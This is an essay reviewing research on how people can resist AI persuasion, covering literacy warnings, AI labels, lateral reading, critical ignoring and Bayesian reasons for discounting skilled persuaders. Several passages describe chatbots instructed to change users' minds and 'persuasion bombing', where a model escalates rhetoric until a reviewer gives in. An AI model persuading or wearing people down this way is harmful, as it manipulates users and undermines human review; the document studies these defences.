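In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tried this with chatbots in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants first read a short paragraph explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may stress one side of an issue. Everyone then exchanged at least three messages with a model instructed to change their minds. GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy in one experiment, and Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political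 questions in the other.

The warning reduced opinion change by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, also telling some participants which side the chatbot would take added no detectable protection. A general reminder that chatbots can have an agenda seems to provide most of the benefit.

The effect looks smaller in points. Unwarned participants moved about 8.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the warning removed about 2.1 of those, a quarter of the shift rather than half. The two fractions differ because people moved much further on some topics than on others, and averaging percentages weights the topics differently from averaging points. Both fractions may understate the protection, because some of the 8.4 points was probably not persuasion and no warning could have prevented it. The chatbot nearly always argued against the participant's first answer, and people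 who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the second time anyway.

We don't know whether the warning improved people's judgment. Their trust in generative AI fell by only 0.8 points, which could be chance, and Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning did not spread distrust. But every chatbot in the experiments had instructions to persuade, and none was honestly correcting a mistake, so the experiments measured the equivalent of H but not F. There is some reason to worry about F, because Modirrousta-Galian and Higham describe an experiment by Clayton and colleagues in which a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones.

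Orchinik and Rand list the effect of warnings on beneficial persuasion as a question for future work. Researchers could settle it by adding a warning to Costello and colleagues' experiment, in which chatbots argued both for and against conspiracy theories. If the warning mainly reduced the effect of the misleading conversations, it would be worth showing to every chatbot user.

Participants also read the warning only once, immediately before the conversation. People might learn to ignore a permanent notice under a chat window, as they do banner advertisements. Bonnie Anderson and colleagues reported in *From Warning to Wallpaper* (2016) that people's brains respond less to a computer security warning each time they see it, and that changing its appearance slows the decline. Warnings also don't give complete protection, since participants in Rand's earlier election experiments shifted their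 views despite knowing the chatbot's purpose.

### Labelling the speaker as an AI

Since 2019 California has banned people from using bots that pretend to be human to sell things or influence votes. Telling people when they are dealing with a bot is a common proposal elsewhere, but in experiments such disclosure has worked poorly as a defence against persuasion.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.7 percentage points. Nearly 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no detectable difference to how much people's opinions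 changed, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they meant to share it.

Chen and colleagues found the same in conversation. In the first of their 2025 experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, introducing itself as a human to some participants and as an AI to others. The difference in persuasion was 0.00 points on a five-point scale (standard error 0.033) immediately afterwards and 0.018 points five weeks later. The conversations had raised support by about 0.36 points, so posing as a human added at most about a fifth to the immediate effect, with 95% confidence. The pattern also holds for accurate persuasion. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes work in which chatbots weakened conspiracy beliefs whether or not people recognised them as AI.

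A label may fail because it identifies a message's source but not the motive behind it, and many people do not associate AI with any motive. Stanford University (2025) reports that Tormala and Lu found people more receptive to an opposing message when told that it came from an AI, because they thought an AI was better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them than a person. For such people, the label makes the message more credible. The assumption that AI has no motive would also explain why Orchinik and Rand's paragraph, which told people that a chatbot can have an agenda, did better than a label alone.

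Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026) reports University of Michigan research in which people turned against chatbots that disagreed with them on social issues. However, a person can dislike a chatbot and still be partly persuaded by its arguments.

### Why people argue less with an AI

Inoculation works partly by getting people to argue back. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and S. Jung which suggest that people argue back less when they think they are talking to an AI. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed their partner was another participant, and others believed it was a chatbot. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies, with instructions to argue for the opposite of whatever the participant had said.

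People who thought they were talking to an AI changed their minds more and openly disagreed less often. They used fewer negations, fewer words like "but" and "however", and fewer statements defending their own position. Tomaino's explanation is that people find it satisfying to change another person's mind, but participants saw little point in arguing with an AI because they thought its position was fixed or that it had no real opinions to change. Arguing also strengthens people's own views by making them think of supporting reasons, and participants who only listened missed this effect.

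Three variations support the explanation. Participants who were told that the AI could be persuaded argued with it more, and its advantage shrank. The same happened when participants had the explicit goal of persuading their partner. When participants read a message they could not answer, the supposed AI had no advantage over the supposed human.

These results are hard to reconcile with the difference of exactly zero that Chen and colleagues measured. The subject may explain part of the gap. Most Americans have heard plenty about immigration, but few people have rehearsed their reasons for exercising in the morning, so thinking of some during the conversation could make a real difference. The style of the conversation may also matter, because Chen and colleagues told their chatbot to listen actively, show understanding and build rapport, which gives people less to argue against, whoever they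 think is speaking. Disclosure made no difference in Chen and colleagues' results and left people easier to persuade in the others, so it did not protect people in either case.

Tomaino's variations suggest a simple remedy: telling people to treat a chatbot's view as open to challenge and try to change it. Arguing with the chatbot can backfire, though, because an AI can answer every objection. MIT Sloan describes what researchers call "persuasion bombing", in which a language model responds to a user's challenge by defending its answer with escalating rhetoric until the user is convinced or worn down. Steven Randazzo, one of the researchers, warns that companies often rely on a human reviewer to catch the AI's mistakes, and that this reviewer is the person exposed to the persuasion. McGuire's students wrote their counterarguments on paper and got no reply. Writing down objections before answering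 a chatbot, or without showing them to it, would keep the benefit of arguing and give the AI nothing to rebut, but experimenters have not yet tested this against an AI persuader.

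## Habits of attentional self-control

Inoculation prepares people to argue with the persuasive messages they read, but some researchers would rather people read fewer of them. In *Critical Ignoring as a Core Competence for Digital Citizens* (2023), Anastasia Kozyreva, Sam Wineburg, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ralph Hertwig define critical ignoring as "choosing what to ignore and where to invest one's limited attentional capacities".

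They explain why critical thinking is not enough in the World Economic Forum's *Critical thinking is great, but in a world full of information* (2023). Someone who thought critically about every page would have no time left to read the good ones. Someone who studies a dishonest page closely has also given its makers the attention they wanted. The researchers recommend three habits:

- Self-nudging means removing temptations from one's own surroundings, for example by switching off notifications or allowing messages only at set times.
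- Lateral reading means leaving an unfamiliar page to find out who is behind it before reading further.
- Not feeding the trolls means refusing to reply to people who provoke others for attention or stage a debate where none exists.

Self-nudging mostly reduces exposure, while the other two habits reduce attention.

### Why changing the situation beats willpower

Angela Duckworth, Tamar Gendler and James Gross explain in *Situational Strategies for Self-Control* (2016) why self-nudging should work better than willpower. They describe temptation as a sequence in which a person enters a situation, notices something tempting, thinks about how pleasant it would be and feels an urge to act. The urge tends to grow with each step, so it is easiest to stop early. For example, someone who leaves their phone in the kitchen at bedtime makes one decision while the phone is quiet, instead of having to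 resist each notification in bed while tired.

Duckworth and colleagues tested this in *A Stitch in Time* (2016). They randomly assigned some high school students to change their surroundings, such as by putting distractions out of sight, and others to resist temptation through willpower. Over the following week, the first group was more likely to meet its study goals than the second group or students given no strategy. An experiment with college students had a similar result, partly because those who changed their surroundings felt less tempted. Both experiments were short and concerned studying, so they support the general principle more than any particular defense against persuasion.

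The principle matters more when the persuader is skilled, since a better argument doesn't make a phone in the kitchen any harder to ignore.

### Experiments with phones

Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested a form of self-nudging in *Digital Addiction* (2022). They recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. Nobody paid them to use the limits, but their use of these apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks.

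The researchers paid another random group to use the apps less for three weeks. Its members used them 56 minutes less a day while the payments lasted, 19 minutes less in the next three weeks and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Part of the habit had changed, but most of the reduction depended on the money.

People who always did what they planned would have no reason to limit their own future use. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song therefore treat the demand for limits as evidence of self-control problems, and estimate that these problems account for 31% of social media use. That estimate depends on their economic model, whereas the 22-minute figure comes from directly comparing randomly assigned groups.

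The app one sec adds a short delay instead of a limit. When someone taps an app such as Instagram, it makes them wait a few seconds and then asks whether they still want to open it. David Grüning, Frederik Riedel and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen followed 280 users for six weeks in *Directing Smartphone Use through the Self-Nudge App One Sec* (2023). Users backed out of 36% of their attempts to open an app, and they made 37% fewer attempts in the sixth week than in the first. The study had no comparison group, its users had chosen to install one sec, and Riedel developed the app. The researchers also tested the app's features in a separate experiment. Offering a way to back out helped most, and the delay also helped, but a message asking people to reflect did not.

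In *Blocking Mobile Internet on Smartphones* (2025), Noah Castelo and colleagues tested a stricter approach, asking 467 people to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text, and go online on a computer. In the group that started first, average phone use fell from 314 minutes a day to 161. Well-being and mental health improved by roughly half a standard deviation, and sustained attention improved by about as much as it normally declines over ten years of ageing.

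However, only about a quarter of participants kept the block on for at least 10 of the 14 days, even though all had volunteered. After the two weeks, phone use rose most of the way back to its old level. A strict block therefore helps people who keep it on, but most people don't, so a mild limit that they tolerate for months may prevent more exposure.

### Spending less time and being persuaded less

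None of these experiments tested whether people became harder to persuade. Castelo and colleagues measured sustained attention with a task in which people watch a stream of pictures and respond to one kind but not another. Someone who gets better at this task may not get better at noticing what a one-sided argument leaves out.

Using an app less also reduces persuasion only to the extent that the person sees fewer persuasive messages. If someone sees 100 political posts a week, spread evenly over their time on the app, and cuts their use by 16%, they will still see about 84. This reduction will hardly affect a persuader who needs only one conversation. Some of the 22 minutes saved may go to other sources of persuasion, including a chatbot.

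Experiments in which people stopped using a social media platform give better evidence about opinions. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. The users' political views became less polarised by 0.16 standard deviations, but their knowledge of the news fell by 0.19 standard deviations. A larger experiment before the 2020 election studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Those who left for six weeks had almost the same level of polarisation and the same opinions of the candidates as those who stayed. Leaving Facebook may have reduced votes for Donald Trump, but the evidence did not meet the standard the researchers had set in advance.

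Leaving a platform for a few weeks does not reliably change political opinions, and it can cut people off from accurate news. But participants in these experiments kept hearing about the election from television, friends and other websites, so the results are weak evidence of what happens when someone avoids a persuader who reaches them through only one channel.

### A lateral reading check, step by step

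Lateral reading bears more directly on persuasion, because people use it to decide whether a source deserves their attention. The method comes from Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, who watched 10 professional fact checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate websites. In one task, participants judged an article on minimumwage.com which argued that if America raised wages as Denmark had, food prices would rise and jobs would become scarcer. One fact checker proceeded as follows:

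1. She looked at the article for six seconds and opened the site's "About" page, which said that the site was a project of the Employment Policies Institute.
2. She opened the institute's own website in a new tab. It described itself as a non-profit research organisation, which she called "profoundly not helpful".
3. After just over half a minute, she searched for the institute's name. She skipped the first four results and chose an entry on SourceWatch, which called the institute one of several front groups created by a public relations firm.
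4. She followed SourceWatch's citation to a radio story and searched the text for the institute's name. It quoted a *New York Times* reporter who had visited the address and seen no evidence of an institute there.
5. A little over two minutes after starting, she returned to the article and concluded that the site was "advancing an agenda".

The firm, Berman and Company, lobbies for restaurants and hotels. All ten fact checkers traced the site to the firm, as did six of the historians and 40% of the students. The fact checkers took 51 seconds on average to find the institute, the historians 3 minutes 40 seconds, and the students 5 minutes 18 seconds.

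Most of the others stayed on the page and judged it by its appearance. In another task, 60% of the students considered the American College of Pediatricians, a splinter group with a few hundred members, more reliable than the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000. Seven of the ten historians commented on the references at the end of the splinter group's article, usually as a reason to trust it. An AI system can now produce scholarly references, a sober tone and a tidy layout for almost nothing, so these features are even weaker signs of quality than they were in 2017.

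Readers who leave the page also need some skill at searching. One historian typed the site's name with a space in the wrong place and got a full page of results from the organisation she was investigating. Fact checkers read through the search results before choosing one, a habit that Stanford News' *Stanford scholars observe 'experts' to see how they evaluate the credibility* (2017) calls click restraint. A persuader can push its own pages to the top of the results, so the first link is often a poor choice.

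Knowing who paid for an article does not settle whether it is true. The Danish hamburger prices on minimumwage.com may have been correct. The check gave the fact checker a reason to look for an independent economist's view, or to stop reading if the subject didn't matter to her. Someone who rejects everything with a commercial sponsor will reject many accurate articles.

### Classroom trials

Ten fact checkers might do well because of their experience rather than their method, so researchers have tried teaching the method to students. Breakstone (2025), in *Digital Literacy in an Age of AI*, counts 14 studies with about 10,000 participants in six countries.

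One of the largest studies of lateral reading, funded by Google's charitable arm, took place in an American school district. Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, compared 271 high school students who had six lessons over three months with 228 who had their usual government classes. The students who took the lessons improved more. Andrews (2022), in *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online*, reports that their scores roughly doubled but still reached only half of the possible points.

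Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021) ran a trial with college students, reported in *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*. They compared 136 students who spent six class sessions on lateral reading with 94 who took the standard civics course. The same four instructors taught both versions. Each student then judged four items, such as a photograph of supposedly mutated flowers near the Fukushima nuclear plant. To succeed, students had to look outside the page and decide correctly how far to trust the item.

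The taught students succeeded on 1.07 of the four items on average, and the others on 0.03. The improvement was large, but 39% of the taught students did not succeed on any item. The test included trustworthy items as well as false ones, so general suspicion would not have earned a high score. That makes it a better test of judgment than those used in many early studies of inoculation games.

Students seem to learn to leave a page more easily than they learn to interpret what they find elsewhere. In *Lateral reading*, Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) gave 87 students four one-hour online lessons and asked them to evaluate a website that disputes climate science. The number who looked at another source rose from 3 to 67, but only 36 of those 67 raised a sound objection to the site. The other 31 either trusted it or rejected it for an irrelevant reason. *Measuring what matters* describes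 a ninth-grade biology class in which some students discovered that a site had funding from large companies such as Exxon Mobil and took this as a sign of credibility.

Searching online can even make people more likely to believe false news. Kevin Aslett and colleagues found this in *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase Its Perceived Veracity* (2024), when they asked people to judge recent articles and told some of them to search online first. The effect was concentrated among those whose searches returned low-quality sources. These people mostly searched for the claim itself, without training in lateral reading. When a false story is new, the first sites to repeat it may fill the search results before anyone has published a correction.

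### How long the lessons last

Brodsky and colleagues gave their final test about two weeks after the last practice session, too soon to show whether students would keep using the method they had learned. In a Swedish school trial, Nygren and Efimova tested a half-hour fact-checking workshop with 182 students, alongside the inoculation game. Three months later, 13% of the workshop students used a search engine or another digital tool to check the test posts, compared with 12% before the workshop, and their judgments had not clearly improved.

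The effects of a school programme in Rwanda faded less. Over a school term, it taught students to judge claims about health treatments, which is a different skill from lateral reading. *What is the effect of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention* reports that 58% of taught students passed a test at the end of that term and 50.5% passed a year later, compared with about 19% in the comparison schools each time. The programmes differed in too many ways to isolate the cause, but a term of teaching is more likely to form a habit than half an hour.

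### Leaving provocateurs unanswered

The third habit is not replying, which takes no time. An angry reply gives a provocateur attention, and on many platforms it also shows the original post to more people. Ignoring an automated persuader also denies it feedback it could use to test its messages.

However, other people may still read the unanswered post. In *Effective Strategies for Rebutting Science Denialism in Public Discussions* (2019), Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch found that a science denier did the most damage to an audience's attitudes when nobody answered. Rebutting the facts or exposing the denier's techniques reduced the damage. Ignoring a provocateur can therefore protect one reader while leaving others exposed. In their World Economic Forum article, Kozyreva and her co-authors call ignoring trolls only a first line of defence. They say that people should also block and report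 trolls, and that platforms should moderate and debunk.

### What the habits cost and who keeps them up

At two minutes per check, someone who meets 20 unfamiliar sources a day would spend 40 minutes reading laterally. Few people will do that, so the rest have to ignore most sources without checking them. An interview published by Stanford Graduate School of Education recommends spending no more than a minute on an unfamiliar website before leaving to search for information about it. A less time-consuming rule is to check a source only before acting on what it says, which might mean one or two checks a day.

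*Citizens Versus the Internet* (Kozyreva, Lewandowsky and Hertwig, 2020) recommends managing information through deliberate ignorance, which means choosing not to know something one could easily find out. A person can make this a habit by adopting a standing rule, such as never reading investment offers from strangers or anonymous political messages forwarded by acquaintances. Such a rule is practical because one decision covers thousands of messages, but the person will also miss the occasional honest warning from a stranger. Philosophers disagree about when someone may reasonably ignore an argument that could be right.

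Most people check AI answers only some of the time. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans who used AI at least once a month. Only 14 said they always verified its answers, 39 said they never did, and the rest said they sometimes did. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% said they always checked. Different questions and samples could explain part of this gap, but people also report their own habits inaccurately. Before their lessons, students in Brodsky and colleagues' study said they used lateral reading between "sometimes" and "often", but only 7% did it successfully on at least one of four items. The true rate of checking is probably lower than either survey suggests.

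People who keep up these habits may be those who need them least. Users of one sec had already decided to change, and the college students who learned most had also attempted more of their homework. Someone who is lonely, rushed or already absorbed in a chatbot has less reason to install a timer or open a new tab. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed said she would click on a chatbot's sources, but probably not when she was in a hurry. Fraudsters who insist on an answer within the hour rely on people skipping such checks when rushed.

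### When AI writes the pages being checked

Lateral reading depends on finding other sources that are independent of the first. Suppose that any one page has a 20% chance of being wrong about some claim. If three pages err independently, all three will be wrong in about one case in 125. If the same AI system wrote all three, or if they all copied the same text, they may all be wrong in as many as one case in five. A persuader could exploit this by publishing a dozen websites that confirm one another. Sources with a long public record, such as an established newspaper or an encyclopaedia with a visible editing history, therefore become more valuable for checking claims as AI-written pages multiply.

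Search engines now often place an AI summary above the results. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to Google pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary in only 1% of visits. People may see summaries more often for questions that need no further reading, so the summary may not explain the whole difference. But someone who searches for an institute's name and reads only the summary has accepted one system's account of the sources without comparing them.

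AI explanations can also make people worse at checking. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people verify information an AI had extracted from documents. AI-written explanations let participants work quickly but made them less likely to detect errors. A label showing the AI's confidence could have a similar effect. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already double-checked its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

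Relying on a chatbot to check facts may weaken people's own ability to do so. The MIT News article *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes a four-week experiment in which 67 people judged news headlines with images. They were 21% more accurate with a chatbot's help, but by the fourth week their accuracy without it had fallen by 15 percentage points. About a quarter of participants thought they were improving as they got worse. The experiment was small and used only about 50 news items, so boredom or harder items could account for part of the drop. Chatbots that asked guiding questions seemed to leave people with better judgment than chatbots that gave answers, though the questions slowed people down at first.

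A conversation with a chatbot is harder to check than a website, because finding out who is behind it reveals less. Users may learn that a well-known company built the model but not who wrote its instructions for that conversation. Asking the same chatbot to verify its own claim is not an independent check. The Digital Inquiry Group's lesson *AI Chatbot Claims* teaches students to investigate a chatbot's claims through lateral reading. Users have to check claims one at a time, which takes far longer than checking one source. They can save some of that time by checking only the claims their decision depends on, against a source they chose themselves.

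## When refusing to listen is rational

Few people have time to check a chatbot's claims one by one. Someone who can't check an argument or find a flaw in it can still decline to change their mind. This is the strongest filter a person can apply alone, because it works no matter how good the argument is. Declining looks like stubbornness even when it is rational, and some people who do it are just being stubborn.

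### Losing the argument and keeping the belief

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander named this habit in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). Psychologists use "learned helplessness" for giving up after repeated failure, and Alexander had given up on judging arguments about ancient history. When he was young, he read *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's revised history of the ancient Near East, and thought it was obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals and felt stupid for having believed it. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him again, and he changed his mind several more times.

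Alexander escaped Velikovsky's arguments by reading other cranks. Their theories seemed almost as well proven as Velikovsky's, but they contradicted one another. Noah's Flood could not be a folk memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit, so at least some of the arguments that had convinced him were wrong. He concluded that feeling convinced was no guide to the truth in this field. He now accepts what professors of archaeology say. If someone shows him a brilliant new argument about the Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but keep his existing beliefs.

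Alexander limits the policy to subjects he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments. But he thinks people who are easily out-argued should apply it much more widely, because otherwise any politician or crooked businessman could talk them into anything. Their usual rule is to reject whatever sounds "weird". What sounds weird depends on the people around them, and he notes that in some circles it includes the claim that astrology doesn't work.

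An AI persuader can easily out-argue far more people than a human persuader can. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest, AI changed listeners' views more than champion debaters did, so even a well-educated person should expect to lose many arguments with one, including some in which they are right.

The computer engineer Wei Dai predicted systems that would let anyone enter a conclusion and a target audience and get back the most convincing arguments for it. People would then risk having their values hijacked whenever they joined a discussion. *Persuasion Tools*, by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), quotes this prediction alongside a writer called Benquo, who asks whether most people already live in such a world, where taking arguments at face value is "a security vulnerability". Benquo suggests that people without trusted filters would ignore sophisticated arguments and judge whether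 the speaker seems friendly by signs of group membership that are hard to fake.

Kokotajlo thinks people have lived in that world to some extent for millennia. He labels the essay speculation, and expects persuasion tools to improve gradually while defences improve too, so that public reasoning gets somewhat worse but does not collapse. Dai's system now largely exists, and researchers routinely have chatbots argue for a given conclusion. Benquo's fallback looks weaker than it did in 2020, because a chatbot can seem friendly to everyone.

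### What a persuader's success shows

Alexander gives the statistical reason for his policy in a single aside. If false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, the fact that an argument sounds convincing is no evidence, and the listener should keep the belief they started with. Bayes' rule extends this to less extreme cases:

odds after the argument = odds before × (chance of a convincing argument if the claim is true ÷ chance of one if it is false)

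An argument is "convincing" here if the listener finds nothing wrong with it. Suppose a listener gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. An ordinary speaker would produce a convincing argument for it 60% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. A convincing argument is therefore six times as likely if the claim is true, so hearing one should raise the listener's odds to 6 to 4, a 60% chance.

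Now suppose the speaker is a skilled persuader who succeeds 90% of the time when the claim is true and 80% of the time when it is false. The ratio is only 1.125, so the listener's confidence in the claim should rise from 20% to about 22%. Being persuaded becomes weaker evidence for a claim as the speaker gets better at arguing for any claim, true or false.

The table shows the difference for a listener who hears one argument for each of 1,000 claims, 200 of which are true.

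| | Ordinary speaker | Skilled persuader |
|---|---|---|
| True claims argued convincingly | 120 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| False claims argued convincingly | 80 of 800 | 640 of 800 |
| Share of the convincing claims that are true | 60% | 22% |
| Mistakes if the listener believes whatever convinces them | 160 | 660 |
| Mistakes if the listener believes none of the claims | 200 | 200 |

Listening to the ordinary speaker prevents 40 mistakes, but listening in the same way to the persuader adds 460. The listener reasons equally well in both cases. The extra mistakes come from applying a rule that suits the ordinary speaker to the persuader.

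A skilled persuader's failures are still informative. If the listener finds a flaw in the persuader's argument, the chance that the claim is true falls from 20% to 11%, compared with 10% after an ordinary speaker's failure. A listener can therefore sensibly count a bad argument from a chatbot as evidence against its conclusion while giving a good one almost no weight.

Many convincing arguments from one persuader should sway a listener little more than one would. If the arguments were independent, about 15 of them would raise the listener's confidence in the claim from 20% to nearly 60%. But they come from one source with one aim, and a persuader that can find one convincing argument for a false claim can probably find 15.

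All these percentages are invented, and a real listener has to estimate the ratio. Costello and colleagues' results on conspiracy theories suggest that it is close to 1 for a chatbot free to mislead and higher for one told to be accurate. Alexander's experience with rival cranks suggests a way for listeners to estimate it themselves. Before accepting a chatbot's case, they can ask a different chatbot of their own choosing to argue the opposite. If both cases seem unanswerable, their sense of conviction is unreliable on that subject. Using the first chatbot for both sides is less safe, since whoever wrote its instructions could have it argue one side badly.

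The listener's own ignorance lowers the ratio too. Suppose every case for a false claim contains a flaw, which an expert would spot nine times in ten and a beginner one time in ten, and that neither would find a flaw in the case for a true claim. If they find nothing wrong, an expert who starts with 20% confidence in the claim should rise to 71%, but a beginner who starts at the same level should rise only to 22%. The philosopher Jeremy Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, devotes a chapter to how being an amateur can protect what someone knows. He counts a person as open-minded towards an argument only if they are willing to be persuaded after spending time on it, finding each step compelling and failing to locate a flaw. Fantl argues that open-mindedness in this sense is often a mistake, because people can know that a conclusion is false without being able to say where the argument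 for it goes wrong.

A person who cannot answer an argument can keep their belief for now, act on it, and go on thinking about the argument or pass it to someone better placed to judge. This avoids both accepting the argument at once and rejecting it forever, and it does little harm when the decision can wait.

### Arguments that keep their force

The discount applies to how convincing an argument feels, but some arguments can be tested in other ways. Suppose a mathematician presents a proof that a computer program can check, and the program passes nine in ten good proofs but only one in 1,000 bad ones. A listener who gave the proof a 20% chance of being correct can be over 99% confident once it passes. This holds however eloquent the author is, because eloquence doesn't help a bad proof pass the check.

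Listeners can check many everyday claims for themselves. If a chatbot says that a train leaves at 9:40, that a contract contains a cancellation fee, or that a sum has been added up wrongly, the listener can look at the timetable, read the contract, or redo the sum. Someone who ignored these claims because a chatbot made them would lose good information for no benefit.

A listener can check a fact and still not know why the persuader chose it. Suppose 100 newspapers report a football score, and each independently has a 1% chance of getting it wrong. There is a 63% chance that at least one prints the wrong score. A persuader who wants to deny the result can often find such a paper and show it to the listener, who can confirm that the report is real. The quotation is accurate but almost worthless as evidence about the match. To judge it, the listener needs to know what the other 99 papers reported.

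Claims are therefore best protected when a check can settle the whole question, as with a proof. Political arguments that rest on a selection of facts are at the other extreme. Moral arguments may be harder still to check, because listeners often have only their own reaction to check them against.

### The dogmatism paradox

A policy of ignoring good arguments can easily go too far. The philosopher Saul Kripke found an argument, which he presented in a 1972 talk, that seems to justify ignoring all evidence against anything a person knows. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) sets out his steps, which run roughly as follows:

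1. Ann knows that her train leaves at 9:40.
2. If the train does leave at 9:40, any evidence that it doesn't is misleading.
3. Ann can work this out, so she knows that any such evidence is misleading.
4. She wants above all to avoid losing a true belief or gaining a false one.
5. So she should resolve now to let no future evidence change her mind.

Each step looks reasonable, but the conclusion would have Ann ignore the station's announcement that the train leaves at 9:20.

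Bernhard Salow (2024), in *Fallibility and Dogmatism*, recounts Gilbert Harman's standard reply from 1973, which is that knowledge can be lost. Once Ann hears the announcement, she no longer knows when the train leaves, so she no longer knows that the announcement is misleading, and she can't ignore it. Kripke answered that his point concerned a decision made in advance. Harman's reply does not explain why Ann, while she still knows the departure time, shouldn't cover her ears or avoid everyone who might disagree with her.

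Salow answers this part of the puzzle by pointing out that Ann has a reason to cover her ears only if she thinks the announcement might give her strong evidence against 9:40. On one view of how beliefs should change, anyone who thinks that doesn't yet have a justified belief in 9:40, so the argument for covering her ears doesn't apply. On the rival view, she can hold both beliefs, but she should then ask whether she would be worse off if the announcement changed her mind. An announcement strong enough to do that would also suggest she had been wrong, so she has no reason to think she would be worse off.

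Salow's defence of listening has exceptions that matter a great deal for AI persuaders. He assumes that people will respond rationally to evidence. Where they won't, he says, avoiding it need not be dogmatic. The same may hold if they can expect some of the evidence to be false. And someone who reads a newspaper chosen because it disagrees with them can reasonably keep their belief, since choosing that way turns up false reports most of the time. A chatbot instructed to change someone's mind chooses its evidence the same way, some of its claims are likely to be false, and it may produce them faster than the listener can think. Station announcements have none of these features. The case for refusing to hear a persuader therefore doesn't extend to refusing to hear the other side in general.

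Kripke allowed that "sometimes the dogmatic strategy is a rational one". *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* goes further and defends ignoring all counter-evidence to something a person knows, when all they care about is avoiding error on that point. A guard who knows that a passenger is unarmed has no need to search him. This defence is weak in practice because people cannot reliably tell what they know from what they only think they know. If someone is certain of 100 things and right about 95, dogmatism also protects the five false beliefs.

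How a person treats arguments for their own side shows whether they are discounting fairly or being dogmatic. The Bayesian reason for ignoring a skilled persuader applies equally when the persuader agrees with the listener. Suppose someone is 80% sure of a view and hears three convincing arguments for it from a persuader. If they discount these properly, counting all three as one, they end up about 82% sure. If they treat them as independent arguments from an ordinary speaker, they end up 99.9% sure. People who dismiss every clever argument against their party but welcome every clever argument for it are following Kripke's conclusion, even if they say they are guarding against manipulation.

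### Distrust that someone else has taught

Other people can also encourage such lopsided distrust on purpose. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two situations that people often confuse. In an epistemic bubble, members don't hear certain voices, perhaps because none of their friends share articles from the other side. In an echo chamber, members may hear outsiders, but someone has given them reasons to distrust what outsiders say. Nguyen builds on work by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella and compares this to how cults indoctrinate recruits. Once members distrust everyone outside, they depend too heavily on the few approved sources inside the group.

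Exposure to the missing voices can burst a bubble, as it partly did for the Fox News viewers who watched CNN, but it can make an echo chamber worse. If a leader has told followers that doctors will call them deluded because drug companies pay for it, a doctor who calls them deluded fulfills the prediction.

These followers use the same arithmetic as Alexander. They believe that doctors would attack the group just as convincingly whether it was right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 and the attack gives them no evidence either way. Their reasoning is sound, but it starts from a poorly supported estimate. Alexander based his estimate on having been convinced by theories that could not all be true. The followers took theirs from their leader, who benefits from it and has in effect inoculated them against the doctors.

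AI could make this kind of distrust easier to produce. Kokotajlo expects ideological movements to use persuasion tools on their own members as well as on outsiders, to strengthen members against rivals. A chatbot that argued for a movement every day could explain away each objection as soon as a member met it. Members would experience this as protection from manipulation. A general public warning that AI is manipulative could help such a group if members applied it to every chatbot except their own.

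### Whether people are already vigilant

Advice to be less trusting assumes that people are too trusting, and some psychologists doubt it. Dan Sperber and colleagues proposed in 2010 that humans have evolved mechanisms of epistemic vigilance. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) summarises this vigilance as adjusting trust to the reliability of the source and the plausibility of the content. Hugo Mercier and Sperber later argued that reasoning itself evolved mainly for arguing with others, and so equips people to evaluate the arguments they hear. In *Not Born Yesterday*, Mercier argues that people are much less gullible than most of us think and that most attempts at mass persuasion fail.

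*Under the Influence* (2026) cites research by Oktar and colleagues in which a Bayesian model best described how people weighed advice. In the model, a listener considers what the adviser knows and wants before deciding how far to follow the advice, roughly as recommended in the table above. But *Under the Influence* also cites Fang and colleagues, who found that listeners draw conclusions from a speaker's choice of words without guarding against speakers who choose words to prompt those conclusions. For example, a salesman who has sold only two of a product might say "nobody has returned one this month" to imply that it is reliable.

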